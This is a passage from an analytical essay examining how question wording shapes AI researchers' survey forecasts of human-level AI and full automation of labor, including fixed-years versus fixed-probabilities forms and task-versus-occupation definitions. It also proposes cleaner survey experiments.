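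Partition dependence doesn't explain the Go gap either. It would pull the fixed-years group towards a 50% chance at 20 years, but the group gave only half that.

The dissertation's results are also relevant to how a survey team turns answers into dates. Gamma curves, which Grace and colleagues use, matched people's answers more closely than simpler exponential curves did, but the exponential curves gave better forecasts. This suggests that the gamma curves were fitting noise in the answers. When an event happened long after the last date in the question, the forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. The 2016 survey's fixed-years question about HLMI stopped at 40 years, and the pooled forecast crossed 50% at 45. For the half of respondents who got that question, the team therefore had to extrapolate the curve to reach the headline date.

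*Lay understanding of probability distributions* reports experiments in which researchers controlled the information each participant saw, so they knew the right answer. People who built a whole distribution on a screen gave more accurate averages and ranges than people who answered direct questions about them. But the participants had just seen the relevant information, and an interface can't give forecasters that information about when an AI milestone will be reached.

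### The units of the answer

Answers can also change when a question asks for the same probability in different units. Fischhoff and Don MacGregor asked four groups how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with each condition died. A second group learned how many people had the condition and estimated the number of deaths. A third group estimated how many people survived for each one who died. The fourth group learned the number of deaths and estimated how many people had survived.

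Each of these answers can be converted into deaths per 100,000. Slovic and colleagues printed the converted averages (geometric means, which limit the influence of very large answers) beside the true rates. Five of the thirteen conditions show the pattern:

| Condition | Death rate | Number who died | Survivors per death | Number who survived | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |
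| Tuberculosis | 852 | 1,783 | 188 | 8,520 | 1,535 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Asthma | 155 | 12 | 14 | 599 | 33 |
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |

For heart attacks, the highest answer was about 210 times the lowest. The most accurate format varied by condition. Asking for the number of deaths came closest for influenza and tuberculosis, and asking for the death rate came closest for diabetes and heart attacks.

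The order of the conditions was much more stable than the numbers. Strokes, heart attacks and cancer ranked among the four deadliest in every format. People seem to have had a fair idea of which conditions were more dangerous, but no particular number in mind until they were asked for one. AI researchers might likewise agree on which milestones will come first but give very different dates depending on how they are asked.

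The Forecasting Research Institute reported an even larger difference in 2023. It asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. When people had to answer with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X", and saw the odds of some rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

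The two versions differed in both their units and their examples, so the medians don't show how much of the change came from each. Both probably contributed. Few people think to type 0.00001 into a box for percentages, so 1% can feel like the smallest serious answer. The lightning example gives people a tiny number as an anchor, and someone who considers extinction less likely than a lightning strike will answer with an even smaller number.

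The experiment gives strong reason for caution about very small probabilities. It is less informative about the middle of the scale, where most of the AI survey's headline dates come from, because "50%" and "1 in 2" are equally easy to write and understand. The survey answers most likely to be affected are the low percentages that sceptical respondents give for the next ten years.

### Experts and distant dates

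Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public, who knew far less about the topics than AI researchers know about AI. Knowledge seems to reduce the effects. Thirteen mechanics who saw the full fault tree gave 44.1% of failures to the causes that the first short tree left out or grouped under "all other problems". Sixteen mechanics who saw the short tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%. They had moved about two fifths of the missing causes' share to that category, compared with about a sixth for the students. Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh given these figures. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject also adjusted too little for missing branches, but they were less biased than people who knew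 less.

Experts can still be badly overconfident. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained the actual height. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, there would have been a 1 in 128 chance of this. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one unusual patch of clay could have thrown off all seven predictions.

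The mechanics had also spent years finding out why particular cars wouldn't start. AI researchers get no such feedback on when machines will be able to do every job, because that has never happened. Their technical knowledge is much more useful for understanding current systems than for predicting 2060, so in making this forecast they may be more like the students than the mechanics.

These questions also differ from AI forecasts in how soon the answers could be checked. People forecasting the rouble had a current price to start from and could soon compare their answer with the result. The distance to Peking and the death rate from asthma were already in reference books. AI forecasters have so little to base their answers on or check them against that wording might shift their forecasts more than it shifted any of these answers, but this is conjecture. Measuring the effect among AI researchers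 requires experiments on AI researchers, such as the randomised comparisons within the surveys.

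## Survey experiments: asking for a year or for a probability

The AI Impacts surveys randomly assign respondents either fixed-probabilities or fixed-years questions, so they contain an experiment much like the ones psychologists ran on cars and death rates. Respondents who get fixed-years questions usually forecast later dates. In the 2023 survey, their 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away, compared with 17 for the fixed-probabilities group.

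### What the random split rules out

Random assignment keeps respondents from choosing their own form. If they could choose, sceptics might prefer typing a low probability to naming a year. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues also kept each person on the same form throughout the survey to minimise confusion.

Because each respondent kept to one form, a fixed-years group that happened to include more sceptics would give later dates for laundry, surgery and HLMI alike. The same result on dozens of questions is therefore not dozens of independent confirmations. But a large imbalance is very unlikely in groups as big as those of 2023, when 875 people answered the HLMI question in one form and 837 in the other. The team also drew a new split for each survey, and the fixed-years dates were generally later in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

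The groups could still become unequal after the split if more people skipped questions in one form than in the other. The most skipped question in 2023 was the fixed-probabilities version of when the job of AI researcher would become automatable. About 90% of the people who saw it answered. Some of the others may have had no year to give because they expected it never to happen. But even if all of them would have said "never", the median for the whole group would only move to the answer now at the 55th percentile.

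### High-level machine intelligence in 2016

In the 2016 survey, the fixed-probabilities group gave median answers for HLMI of 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. The fixed-years group gave median probabilities of 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40.

The last of those dates should have been 50 years, but a typing error made it 40. The group asked for a year gave 40 years as its median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the group asked for a probability gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years. Because both answers refer to the same date, we can compare them without guessing at the shape of a curve.

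Grace and colleagues also estimated the effect on individual forecasts. They took the 50% date from each person's fitted curve and used a regression to separate the influence of several factors on the logarithm of the number of years until that date. The factors were gender, citations, seniority, the region where the person had been an undergraduate, and the question form. The term for the fixed-probabilities form was −0.34, with a p-value of 0.044. If the form made no difference, chance alone would produce a term at least this far from zero about 4% of the time.

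Because the outcome is a logarithm, the term corresponds to a ratio of e^(−0.34), or about 0.71. People who got the fixed-probabilities form therefore gave dates about 29% closer than similar people who got the other form. With a standard error of 0.17, the 95% interval runs from about 1% closer to 49% closer. The regression gives reasonable support for the direction of the effect but little information about its size.

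The 29% figure depends on how the team coded the question form. They "standardized inputs", which usually means dividing each factor by its standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a factor that splits people evenly into two groups. If the team divided the question form by 0.5, −0.34 would represent only half the difference between the forms, and the fixed-probabilities dates would be about 49% closer rather than 29%.

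The regional results make the smaller figure more likely. The term for North America compared with Asia is 1.05. If the team left region as a plain yes-or-no variable, North Americans gave dates 2.9 times as far away as Asians did, which is close to the ratio of the pooled forecasts (74 years and 30 years). If the team standardised region, the ratio would be about 10, which doesn't fit those forecasts. The team presumably treated question form the same way as region, in which case where people had studied made a much bigger difference to their forecasts than which form they got.

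### Jobs

The survey also used both forms to ask about jobs. Each row of the table below covers a date that the fixed-years form asked about and that was also a median answer in the fixed-probabilities form. The figures are medians from AI Impacts.

| Event | Years from 2016 | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
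| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Occupation expected to be among the last | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 10% | 3% |

For truck drivers, the two groups agreed exactly about the next 10 years but differed by 15 percentage points about the next 20. For surgeons, their 50% dates were 30 and 50 years away.

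The gap for AI researchers is larger still, but we can't tell how much larger. The fixed-probabilities group gave 50 years as the time by which the chance would reach 50%, while the fixed-years group gave only a 10% chance by then. The fixed-years group's probability rose by 9 percentage points between 20 and 50 years. At that rate it would reach 50% after about 180 years, but slightly different answers would move that date by decades.

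At 50 years, the two groups were 40 percentage points apart for both surgeons and AI researchers. The gap in years is wider for AI researchers because the fixed-years group's curve rises very slowly. When people expect something to take a very long time, a modest difference in probability corresponds to a very large difference in dates.

### The milestones and the word "consistently"

AI Impacts wrote of the 2016 results that people "consistently give later forecasts" when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, disputed the word "consistently" after checking ten of the 32 milestones. He found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

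He seems to have misclassified one of his five. For transcribing speech in a noisy room, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within 10 years, while the fixed-years group gave 65%, which is an earlier forecast. With this corrected, the fixed-years group's forecasts were later for four of the ten, the same for three and earlier for three, which makes his objection slightly stronger.

The same check is possible for every milestone where a median year from one form matches a date in the other. Some milestones allow two comparisons, so they appear in more than one row:

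| Chance given by the fixed-probabilities group | Comparisons | Fixed-years forecast later | Same | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 17 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The fixed-years forecasts were later than the fixed-probabilities forecasts in slightly fewer than half of the comparisons at the 50% mark, but in almost all at the 90% mark. For folding laundry, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance within 10 years, while the fixed-years group gave 55%.

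The two groups' curves can cross. For imitating a new Taylor Swift song, the fixed-years group gave a 60% chance within 10 years, against the other group's 50%, but only 75% within 20 years, against 90%. So for many of the nearer milestones, the groups roughly agreed on the 50% date but disagreed about how soon they could be confident that the milestone would be reached.

Each median comes from so few people that any single comparison could be a fluke. But if later and earlier dates were equally likely, at least 14 of 16 comparisons would come out later only about once in 500 times. The true chance is somewhat higher, because each person answered four milestones and so the comparisons aren't fully independent. "Consistently" fairly describes the 90% dates but exaggerates the pattern in the 50% dates.

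AI Impacts had seen the same effect in pilot tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to AI researchers, but AI Impacts gives no figures for the pilots, so it's unclear whether the effect was larger or smaller among the public.

### The same comparison in later surveys

In 2022 the fixed-years form again produced later dates, according to Grace and colleagues, though they give only the combined HLMI date for that year. For 2023 there are figures for each form. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any curve fitting:

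| Event | Fixed probabilities (years to 10%, 50%, 90%) | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20, 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labor | 40, 70, 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the fixed-years group gave it 30%. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave it a 50% chance within 20 years, and the fixed-years group again gave 30%. Both groups expected HLMI much sooner than in 2016, but the difference between their probabilities hadn't changed.

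For full automation, the two groups' forecasts were fairly close at the 10% mark, which one group put at 40 years and the other at 50. The forecasts diverged after that, since the first group reached 50% at 70 years and the second had only reached 10% at 50.

The 2023 answers about retail salespeople show how much the form of the question can change a typical forecast. Among people asked for probabilities at fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years. Among people asked for a year, that forecast would have been later than about 85% of the answers.

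Still, individuals disagreed by more than the effect of the question's form. The middle 70% of fixed-probabilities answers for the 50% date for HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years away, a sevenfold difference, whereas changing the form only doubled the median.

A different team's survey showed no such effect at low probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked AI researchers and the public when AI systems would have experiences of their own. When the question fixed the dates and asked for probabilities, the researchers' median answers were 1% for 2024 and 25% for 2034. A straight line between them reaches 10% in about 2028. When the question fixed the probability at 10% and asked for a year, their median answer was 2030. The fixed-dates forecast was therefore slightly earlier, although the straight line is only a guess at what the researchers would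 have said about the years in between.

### Testing the explanations

The two question forms cover different points on the probability curve, but this can't explain the results in the tables, because they compare the two groups' probabilities for the same date.

The gamma curves don't explain the gap between the two wordings either. In 2023 the median 50% dates for HLMI were 20 and 40 years away before fitting and 17 and 34 years away after it, so the curves made both dates a little earlier but left the ratio at two.

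People also tend to answer in round numbers. In the fixed-probabilities form, 13 of the 32 milestones in 2016 had median answers of 5, 10 and 15 years or 5, 10 and 20 years. Transcribing speech and working out the physical laws of a virtual world both got 5, 10 and 20, but the fixed-years group gave the first a 65% chance within 10 years and the second a 20% chance. Many people asked for a year probably wrote "10" for anything that seemed fairly close.

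Rounding could explain why the fixed-years forecast was earlier for some milestones and later for others at the 50% mark, but it can't easily explain why nearly all the differences at the 90% mark were in the same direction. Rounding to the nearest 10% also moves an answer by at most 5 percentage points, which seems too little to account for the 20-point gap between the groups on HLMI.

Another possibility is that people give very low probabilities to anything they find hard to imagine. In 2016 the median fixed-years answers for full automation were 0% within 10 years, 0.01% within 20 and 3% within 50. Someone who answers 0% may only mean that they can't see how it would happen, while the other form requires them to name a year when the chance reaches 10%. This could well widen the gap for distant events, but the gap also appears for laundry and truck driving, where the dates are near and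 the probabilities are high.

Some people misunderstood the fixed-years question. In 2023 about 200 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because a milestone reached by one date has also been reached by every later date. Some of them had probably tried to divide 100% among the three dates. The survey team removed the falling answers, along with any other answers from the same people that added up to 100%. But the check would have missed someone who always divided 100% in rising order, such as 20%, 30% and 50%. That person meant 20%, 50% and 100%, so the recorded forecast would be far too late.

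This mistake probably contributes a little to the gap, but most people can't have made it. For 26 of the 32 milestones in 2016, the median fixed-years answer for 50 years was 90% or more, which would leave at most 10% to divide between the other two dates. The anonymised answers from 2023 are public, so anyone could count how many of the remaining sets of answers add up to 100%.

The early 90% dates for the milestones fit the laboratory finding that people are overconfident when they choose a value to match a probability. For HLMI and for AI researchers, the 50% dates also differ, so overconfidence can't be the whole cause.

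For these distant events, the cause may be the one suggested for Go, that asking for a year implies the machine will arrive eventually. A sceptic can answer the fixed-years form by typing 0% three times, but on the fixed-probabilities form has to write "never" in a space meant for a number. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* warns that its own fixed-probabilities dates may be too early because respondents had no way to choose "never". A survey could test this by offering a "never" option to a random half of those who get the fixed-probabilities form. If the option made the median much later, the assumption that the machine will eventually arrive would explain a good part of the gap.

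### Averaging the two forms

Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two. In 2023 they gave the same reason for combining them with equal weight. The choice of form matters a great deal to the headline date for HLMI:

| Answers used from the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities only | 17 | 2040 |
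| Both forms | 24 | 2047 |
| Fixed years only | 34 | 2057 |

In the 2016 survey, the pooled date was 45 years away, and the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was 40 years. The median answer to the fixed-years question was still below 50% at the last year it covered. If the probability kept rising by one percentage point a year, as it had between 20 and 40 years, it would reach 50% at about 60 years, or 2076.

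Averaging works well if one form makes people's dates too early and the other makes them too late, because the errors partly cancel. If both forms err in the same direction, the average is less accurate than the better of the two dates. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2033. All three dates in the table would then be too late, and the average would be off by 14 years, compared with 7 for the fixed-probabilities date. If HLMI arrives in 2065, all three would be too early, and the average would be off by 18 years, compared with 8 for the fixed-years date.

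The best argument for the average is that it isn't the worst of the three in either case. Someone who has to use a single date and doesn't know which form to trust can avoid the larger mistake by using the average.

But the average also depends on which forms the survey happened to include. A version that asked about 5, 15 and 30 years might have produced a third set of dates, and there is no particular reason to think the truth lies between the results of the two existing forms. The pooled curve is also spread out partly because researchers are unsure about AI and partly because the two groups read different questions, and a reader can't tell from the curve alone how much each contributes.

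Publishing the two curves side by side would solve that problem. Grace and colleagues do this for HLMI in the appendices of both papers, but the main results and the abstracts give only the combined dates. Adamczewski recommends that even a very short summary give the years by which there is a 20% and an 80% chance, instead of a single 50% date. That would make the forecast look less precise, but it wouldn't show how much of the spread comes from the wording.

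For some purposes, using one form of the question is better than averaging the two. Earlier surveys of AI researchers used fixed probabilities, so AI Impacts compared their results with only the fixed-probabilities answers from its 2016 survey. Including the fixed-years answers would have made researchers seem to have grown more pessimistic when only the question had changed.

The same approach helps in comparing survey rounds. The combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Both rounds used both forms, so a constant effect of the form can't explain this change, even though the change is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two forms in 2023. Grace and colleagues also checked the fixed-probabilities answers separately. After they set aside the most extreme answers, the average time until a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by about 12.5 years, with a confidence interval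 of 7.6 to 17.4, so researchers who answered the same question a year later did expect HLMI sooner.

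## Survey experiments: every task or every occupation

In 2023, the median 50% date for HLMI was twice as far away when people gave probabilities for fixed years as when they named a year for a fixed probability. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a bigger difference. When people named a year, the median 50% date was 20 years away for HLMI (every task) and 70 years away for full automation of labor (every occupation).

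These dates are in the wrong order, since machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The probability of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as that of HLMI, but respondents put it much lower.

AI Impacts assigns these two questions at random as well, so the dates come from comparable groups rather than from the same people.

### The gap in four surveys

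The table gives the year when each survey's pooled forecast reached 50%, with the number of years from the survey in brackets.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap | Ratio of the waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45) | 2138 (122) | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) | 56 years | 4.1 |

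The 2022 and 2023 dates are from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 dates are from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The article also reports that the survey team is unsure why the gap is so large. It gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, which was the date first published. The team later changed its code and data cleaning, which moved the date to 2060.

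The gap between the two dates has almost halved since 2022, but both dates have also moved closer to the present, and the gap has widened slightly relative to the time remaining. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of growing agreement. In the 2024 survey, the wait for full automation was about four times as long as the wait for HLMI.

The full-automation date also changes more between surveys than the HLMI date. From 2016 to 2022, it moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. From 2022 to 2023, it moved 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Much of this difference arises because the pooled probability of full automation rises more slowly, so the same change in probability moves the date further. In the 2023 survey, the probability of HLMI rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. The probability of full automation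 rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. If everyone had added five points to their probabilities, the HLMI date would have moved two or three years earlier and the full-automation date about ten years earlier.

The 48-year change is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among people who got the fixed-probabilities form and found a p-value of 0.0052.

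The 69-year gap overstates the disagreement because the full-automation curve is so flat. A straight line between the two published points gives full automation a probability of about 15% by 2047, the year HLMI reaches 50%. That difference of 35 percentage points is still very large for two questions that should have nearly the same answer.

The survey team averages the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers because it doesn't know which are more accurate. It doesn't average the HLMI and full automation forecasts, although the same argument would apply if the two terms meant the same thing. An equal average would give only about a 33% chance by 2047, so the combined 50% date would be well after 2047, the date headlines usually report.

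### What the full-automation group answered first

People who got the HLMI question read a definition and then gave their forecast. The other group reached the question about all occupations only after dating the four specific jobs and the occupation they had named as likely to be among the last. AI Impacts gives these median answers for 2016:

| Event | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 20 years |
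|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% |

The last column comes from the half of respondents given the fixed-years form. AI Impacts describes the difference between 10% and 0.01% as "a factor of a thousand", which is correct but not very informative, because a few more answers of zero would have made the median zero and the factor infinite. In 2023 the same comparison gave 30% and 2%, a factor of only 15, although the difference in percentage points had grown.

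The AI researcher row shows that the gap doesn't depend entirely on the final question. Respondents expected machines to do every task 10 years before they expected machines to do AI research, which is just one occupation. It was the job they knew best, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap.

The answers for full automation are almost the same as the answers for the occupation each person had just named, which makes sense because all jobs are automatable once the last one is. But the median 50% date for full automation is 10 years earlier than the one for the single job. That couldn't happen if each person had put full automation no earlier than the job they named. So unless different people skipped the two questions, some respondents must have forecast that machines would do every job before they could do the job that respondent had named.

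By the final question, most people were probably estimating when the hardest job they could think of would become automatable, whereas nothing prompted the HLMI group to look for the hardest task.

### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they list several possible causes. Some come from their experience testing the questions, which involves watching people take the survey and explain aloud what they think each question means.

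One candidate is the instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," which appears only before the HLMI question. It comes from Müller and Bostrom, whose question the survey team used as a model. Without this instruction, people who expect a war or some other catastrophe to interrupt research could reasonably give later dates.

The assumption that science continues undisrupted can explain very little of the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years under that assumption, which was the median in 2023, and that a disruption would make automation impossible. If the chance of a disruption is q, the chance of automation without the assumption is 30% × (1 − q). For this to equal the 2% that the other group gave full automation, q would have to be about 93%. Few researchers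 can have thought a disruption within 20 years was that likely.

Respondents may also have estimated when employers would actually replace all workers, despite the instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The wording makes this mistake easier in the full-automation question. The instruction is part of the definition of a fully automatable occupation, which respondents needed several questions earlier to estimate when the four jobs could be automated. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), the final question asks how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen", which sounds more like an economic change than a technical possibility.

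In 2016 the median 50% date was 10 years away for truck drivers and 13.5 for retail salespeople. These look like forecasts of feasibility, because replacing every truck driver in the world would take far longer than inventing a machine that could do the job. Most respondents therefore seem to have started with the intended reading of the question. They may have drifted towards forecasting adoption by the end of the sequence, but the date for AI researchers, which came before the end, was already later than the date for HLMI.

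Grace and colleagues also suggest that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Robots have generally lagged behind software, so this would produce later dates for occupations. However, respondents often named desk jobs as likely to be among the last to become automatable. In 2023 the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49 and the arts, entertainment and sports with 39. This ranking may understate manual jobs, because the classification splits them among construction, repair, production and other categories. But people also expected machines to match surgeons, who work with their hands, 20 years before they match AI researchers.

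Many respondents seem to have thought their own kind of work would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps they were right, or perhaps they knew more about its difficulties. An AI researcher can easily list parts of the job that a machine would struggle with, such as choosing a problem worth a year's work or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong for a mundane reason. The same person may know little about what makes retail work hard. Support theory predicts that thinking of such difficulties makes "not yet" seem more likely, and the occupations sequence repeatedly prompts respondents to think of them.

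"Task" may also suggest something short. The survey's milestones give an idea of what people have in mind when a question describes a single piece of work. In 2023, the pooled 50% date was 17 years away for wiring a new home, 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, and 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. HLMI was slightly later, at 24 years, so respondents could have reached that date by thinking of a few difficult tasks like these and adding a little time. Only one milestone, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, had a later date than HLMI, at 27 years. The two forecasts are consistent because machines could be better than people at every task and still fail at a problem that no person has solved.

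This explanation fits the AI researcher result well. An AI researcher's job involves writing good papers for decades, supervising students and deciding which projects to drop, so it is much larger than the task of writing one good paper. If respondents took "every task" to mean tasks of about that size, they could expect HLMI before the automation of AI researchers without contradicting themselves.

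The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that many respondents had no settled opinion before the survey and formed one on the spot. Some of the survey's other answers support this. In 2023, 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, even though the actual answers were spread over decades. People who had often discussed the subject would presumably have noticed the disagreement. AI Impacts also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest. Thinking about social impacts isn't the same as thinking about dates, but the two probably go together.

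Improvised opinions alone can't explain the gap. If people were making up dates at random, HLMI would sometimes come out later than full automation. Full automation was later by more than 50 years in all four surveys, so something in the questions must lead people to give it later dates. A lack of settled opinions would explain why this effect is so large. If this is right, the gap should be smaller among people who have thought a lot about the subject, which could be checked with the public data from 2023.

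The adoption reading and the assumption about disruption probably contribute a little. Two other explanations fit the answers much better. Asking about occupations may have brought hard jobs vividly to mind, and respondents asked about tasks may have imagined short ones. The survey can't separate these two effects, because in every round the two versions differed in wording, examples and question order all at once.

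### Whether the two definitions are equivalent

If "task" and "occupation" mean different things, part of the gap reflects beliefs about AI rather than a framing effect. But most of the wording supports treating them alike. Both definitions require unaided machines to be better and cheaper than human workers, and both exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself. The questionnaire even uses "task" to refer to an occupation, in the phrase "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply."

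The small remaining differences would mostly make full automation earlier. In its short definitions, AI Impacts describes HLMI as AI that can accomplish every task, while full automation requires only that machines "could be built" for any occupation, so a machine that nobody has built yet would count. People also do plenty of tasks outside any occupation, such as looking after their own children. If these count towards "every task", HLMI is harder to achieve than full automation.

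The cost requirement could also have the opposite effect, making every task automatable before the occupation is. Suppose a caretaker does 50 different things in a week, from clearing drains to calming an angry tenant. For each one, a specialised machine might be cheaper than a person when it runs all day. But one building would need 50 machines that mostly stood idle, and the caretaker might cost less. A strict reader could reply that looking after a building is itself a task, so HLMI hasn't arrived until machines can do that more cheaply too.

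Even on the looser reading, the delay should be short, because designing a general-purpose robot is itself a task. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could therefore design the robot that replaces the caretaker. Grace and colleagues make this point more cautiously, writing that HLMI would imply full automation or suggest that it was close.

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave some idea of how long they expected the delay to be. They were asked to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". According to AI Impacts, the median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 50% within thirty. Being vastly better at all professions is harder than full automation, so by their estimates full automation should have at least a 50% chance within thirty years of HLMI.

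Adding 30 years to the median HLMI forecast of 40 years gives 70 years, while the median forecast for full automation was 90. Medians don't add exactly, so this check is rough, but it suggests that a real difference between the milestones could explain at most about 30 years of the 50-year gap, leaving at least 20 unexplained. The median respondent also gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years of HLMI. It is hard to see why automating the last few occupations would take decades in such a world.

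If the gap arose entirely because the two questions mean different things, it would not be evidence that researchers' forecasts are unreliable. The answers would describe a strange future in which machines beat people at every task but still can't replace them in some jobs for half a century or more. The less of the gap this difference in meaning explains, the more reason there is to doubt both dates, because more of the gap would then result from how the survey team asked the questions.

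*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, presents the 69-year gap as a framing effect but describes HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is Müller and Bostrom's looser definition, which the 2023 survey didn't use. Under that definition the forecasts don't contradict each other, so a reader of the review would have no reason to find a gap surprising, though they might still wonder at its size.

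### Extrapolating from progress in one's own field

The 2016 survey also tried to estimate the timing of human-level AI without asking respondents for a date. Respondents said which area of AI they had worked in longest and for how many years. They then estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time, starting from where it was when they joined. AI Impacts credits the approach to the economist Robin Hanson, who found that it gave much later dates than asking people directly.

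If someone has worked in an area for T years and thinks it has covered a fraction f of the distance in that time, then at the same rate the rest will take T × (1 − f)/f years. A person who has seen 20% of the distance covered in 10 years gets another 40 years. The result is very sensitive to f when f is small. An estimate of 10% would give 90 years, and 5% would give 190. The distance has no agreed unit, so few people can tell whether their field has covered 5% or 10% of it.

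The calculation also assumes a constant rate of progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most respondents thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time there. The median time in the area was five years. Someone with five years' experience might think the area has covered 20% of the distance, and that progress was twice as fast in the second half. The remaining 80% would then take 20 years at the average rate, 15 at the more recent rate, and five if the rate kept doubling every two and a half years.

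AI Impacts published each person's implied date in a graph, but the headline forecast never used the method. It wouldn't have settled the disagreement between the HLMI and full automation forecasts, because respondents estimated the distance to "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area", which is much easier than beating people at everything. A speech recognition researcher might think their own area is close to that level while expecting robotics to take another century.

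The approach avoids some problems with the direct questions. Respondents never see a list of dates or have to name a year, so they can't anchor on one. The approach also makes the assumptions behind the forecast visible, so someone who doubts the constant rate can replace it and recalculate. But uncertainty about the fraction cancels most of these benefits.

### A cleaner experiment

To find out what causes the gap, a survey would need to vary the definition and the earlier questions separately. That takes four groups, of which the existing surveys include two:

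| Definition | No job questions first | Job questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | HLMI question (2047 in the 2023 survey) | Missing |
| Every occupation | Missing | Full-automation question (2116 in the 2023 survey) |

If the word "occupation" causes the late dates, both groups in the bottom row will give them. If thinking about particular jobs causes them, both groups in the right-hand column will. If both matter, the four groups will show roughly how much each contributes and whether the effects reinforce each other.

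All four groups should read the same sentence about scientific disruption. They should also see the reminder about feasibility just before the final question. That question should ask when full automation will be possible rather than when it will happen. If these changes alone brought the full-automation date much closer to the HLMI date, misreading would explain more of the gap than it now appears to.

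The survey has enough respondents for this. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation. Moving 800 people from the HLMI question into the two missing groups would leave more than 900 to answer it as before. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one round to the next to measure changes over time, and adding groups wouldn't interfere with that as long as the old versions stayed in use.

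A further split of the sample could vary the jobs respondents consider. Some might estimate when only truck drivers and retail salespeople will be automated, while others give dates for surgeons and AI researchers or name one of the last occupations to be automated. If vivid hard cases cause the delay, respondents who saw only the easier jobs should give earlier dates for full automation.

The 2022 questionnaire had an optional box after the full-automation question for comments on how people had interpreted the questions. Without running a new survey, the team could sort those comments to get at least a rough idea of how many respondents were thinking about adoption or physical work. A new survey could also show some people the HLMI and full-automation questions on one page. Anyone who put HLMI decades before full automation would then have to explain the gap or change one of the dates.

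## Definitions of human-level AI compared across surveys

Other surveys have used different definitions of human-level AI. Some have asked about machines that can do most jobs, others about machines that can do 90% or 99% of the tasks people do for pay, and one recent panel counted only jobs that aren't mainly physical. Their forecast dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI range from 2028 to 2076.

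Forecasts for a stricter definition of human-level AI should be no earlier than forecasts for a looser one, because any machine that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Forecasts mostly follow this rule when the same people answer for several definitions, but often don't when different people answer for each one.

### What each definition demands

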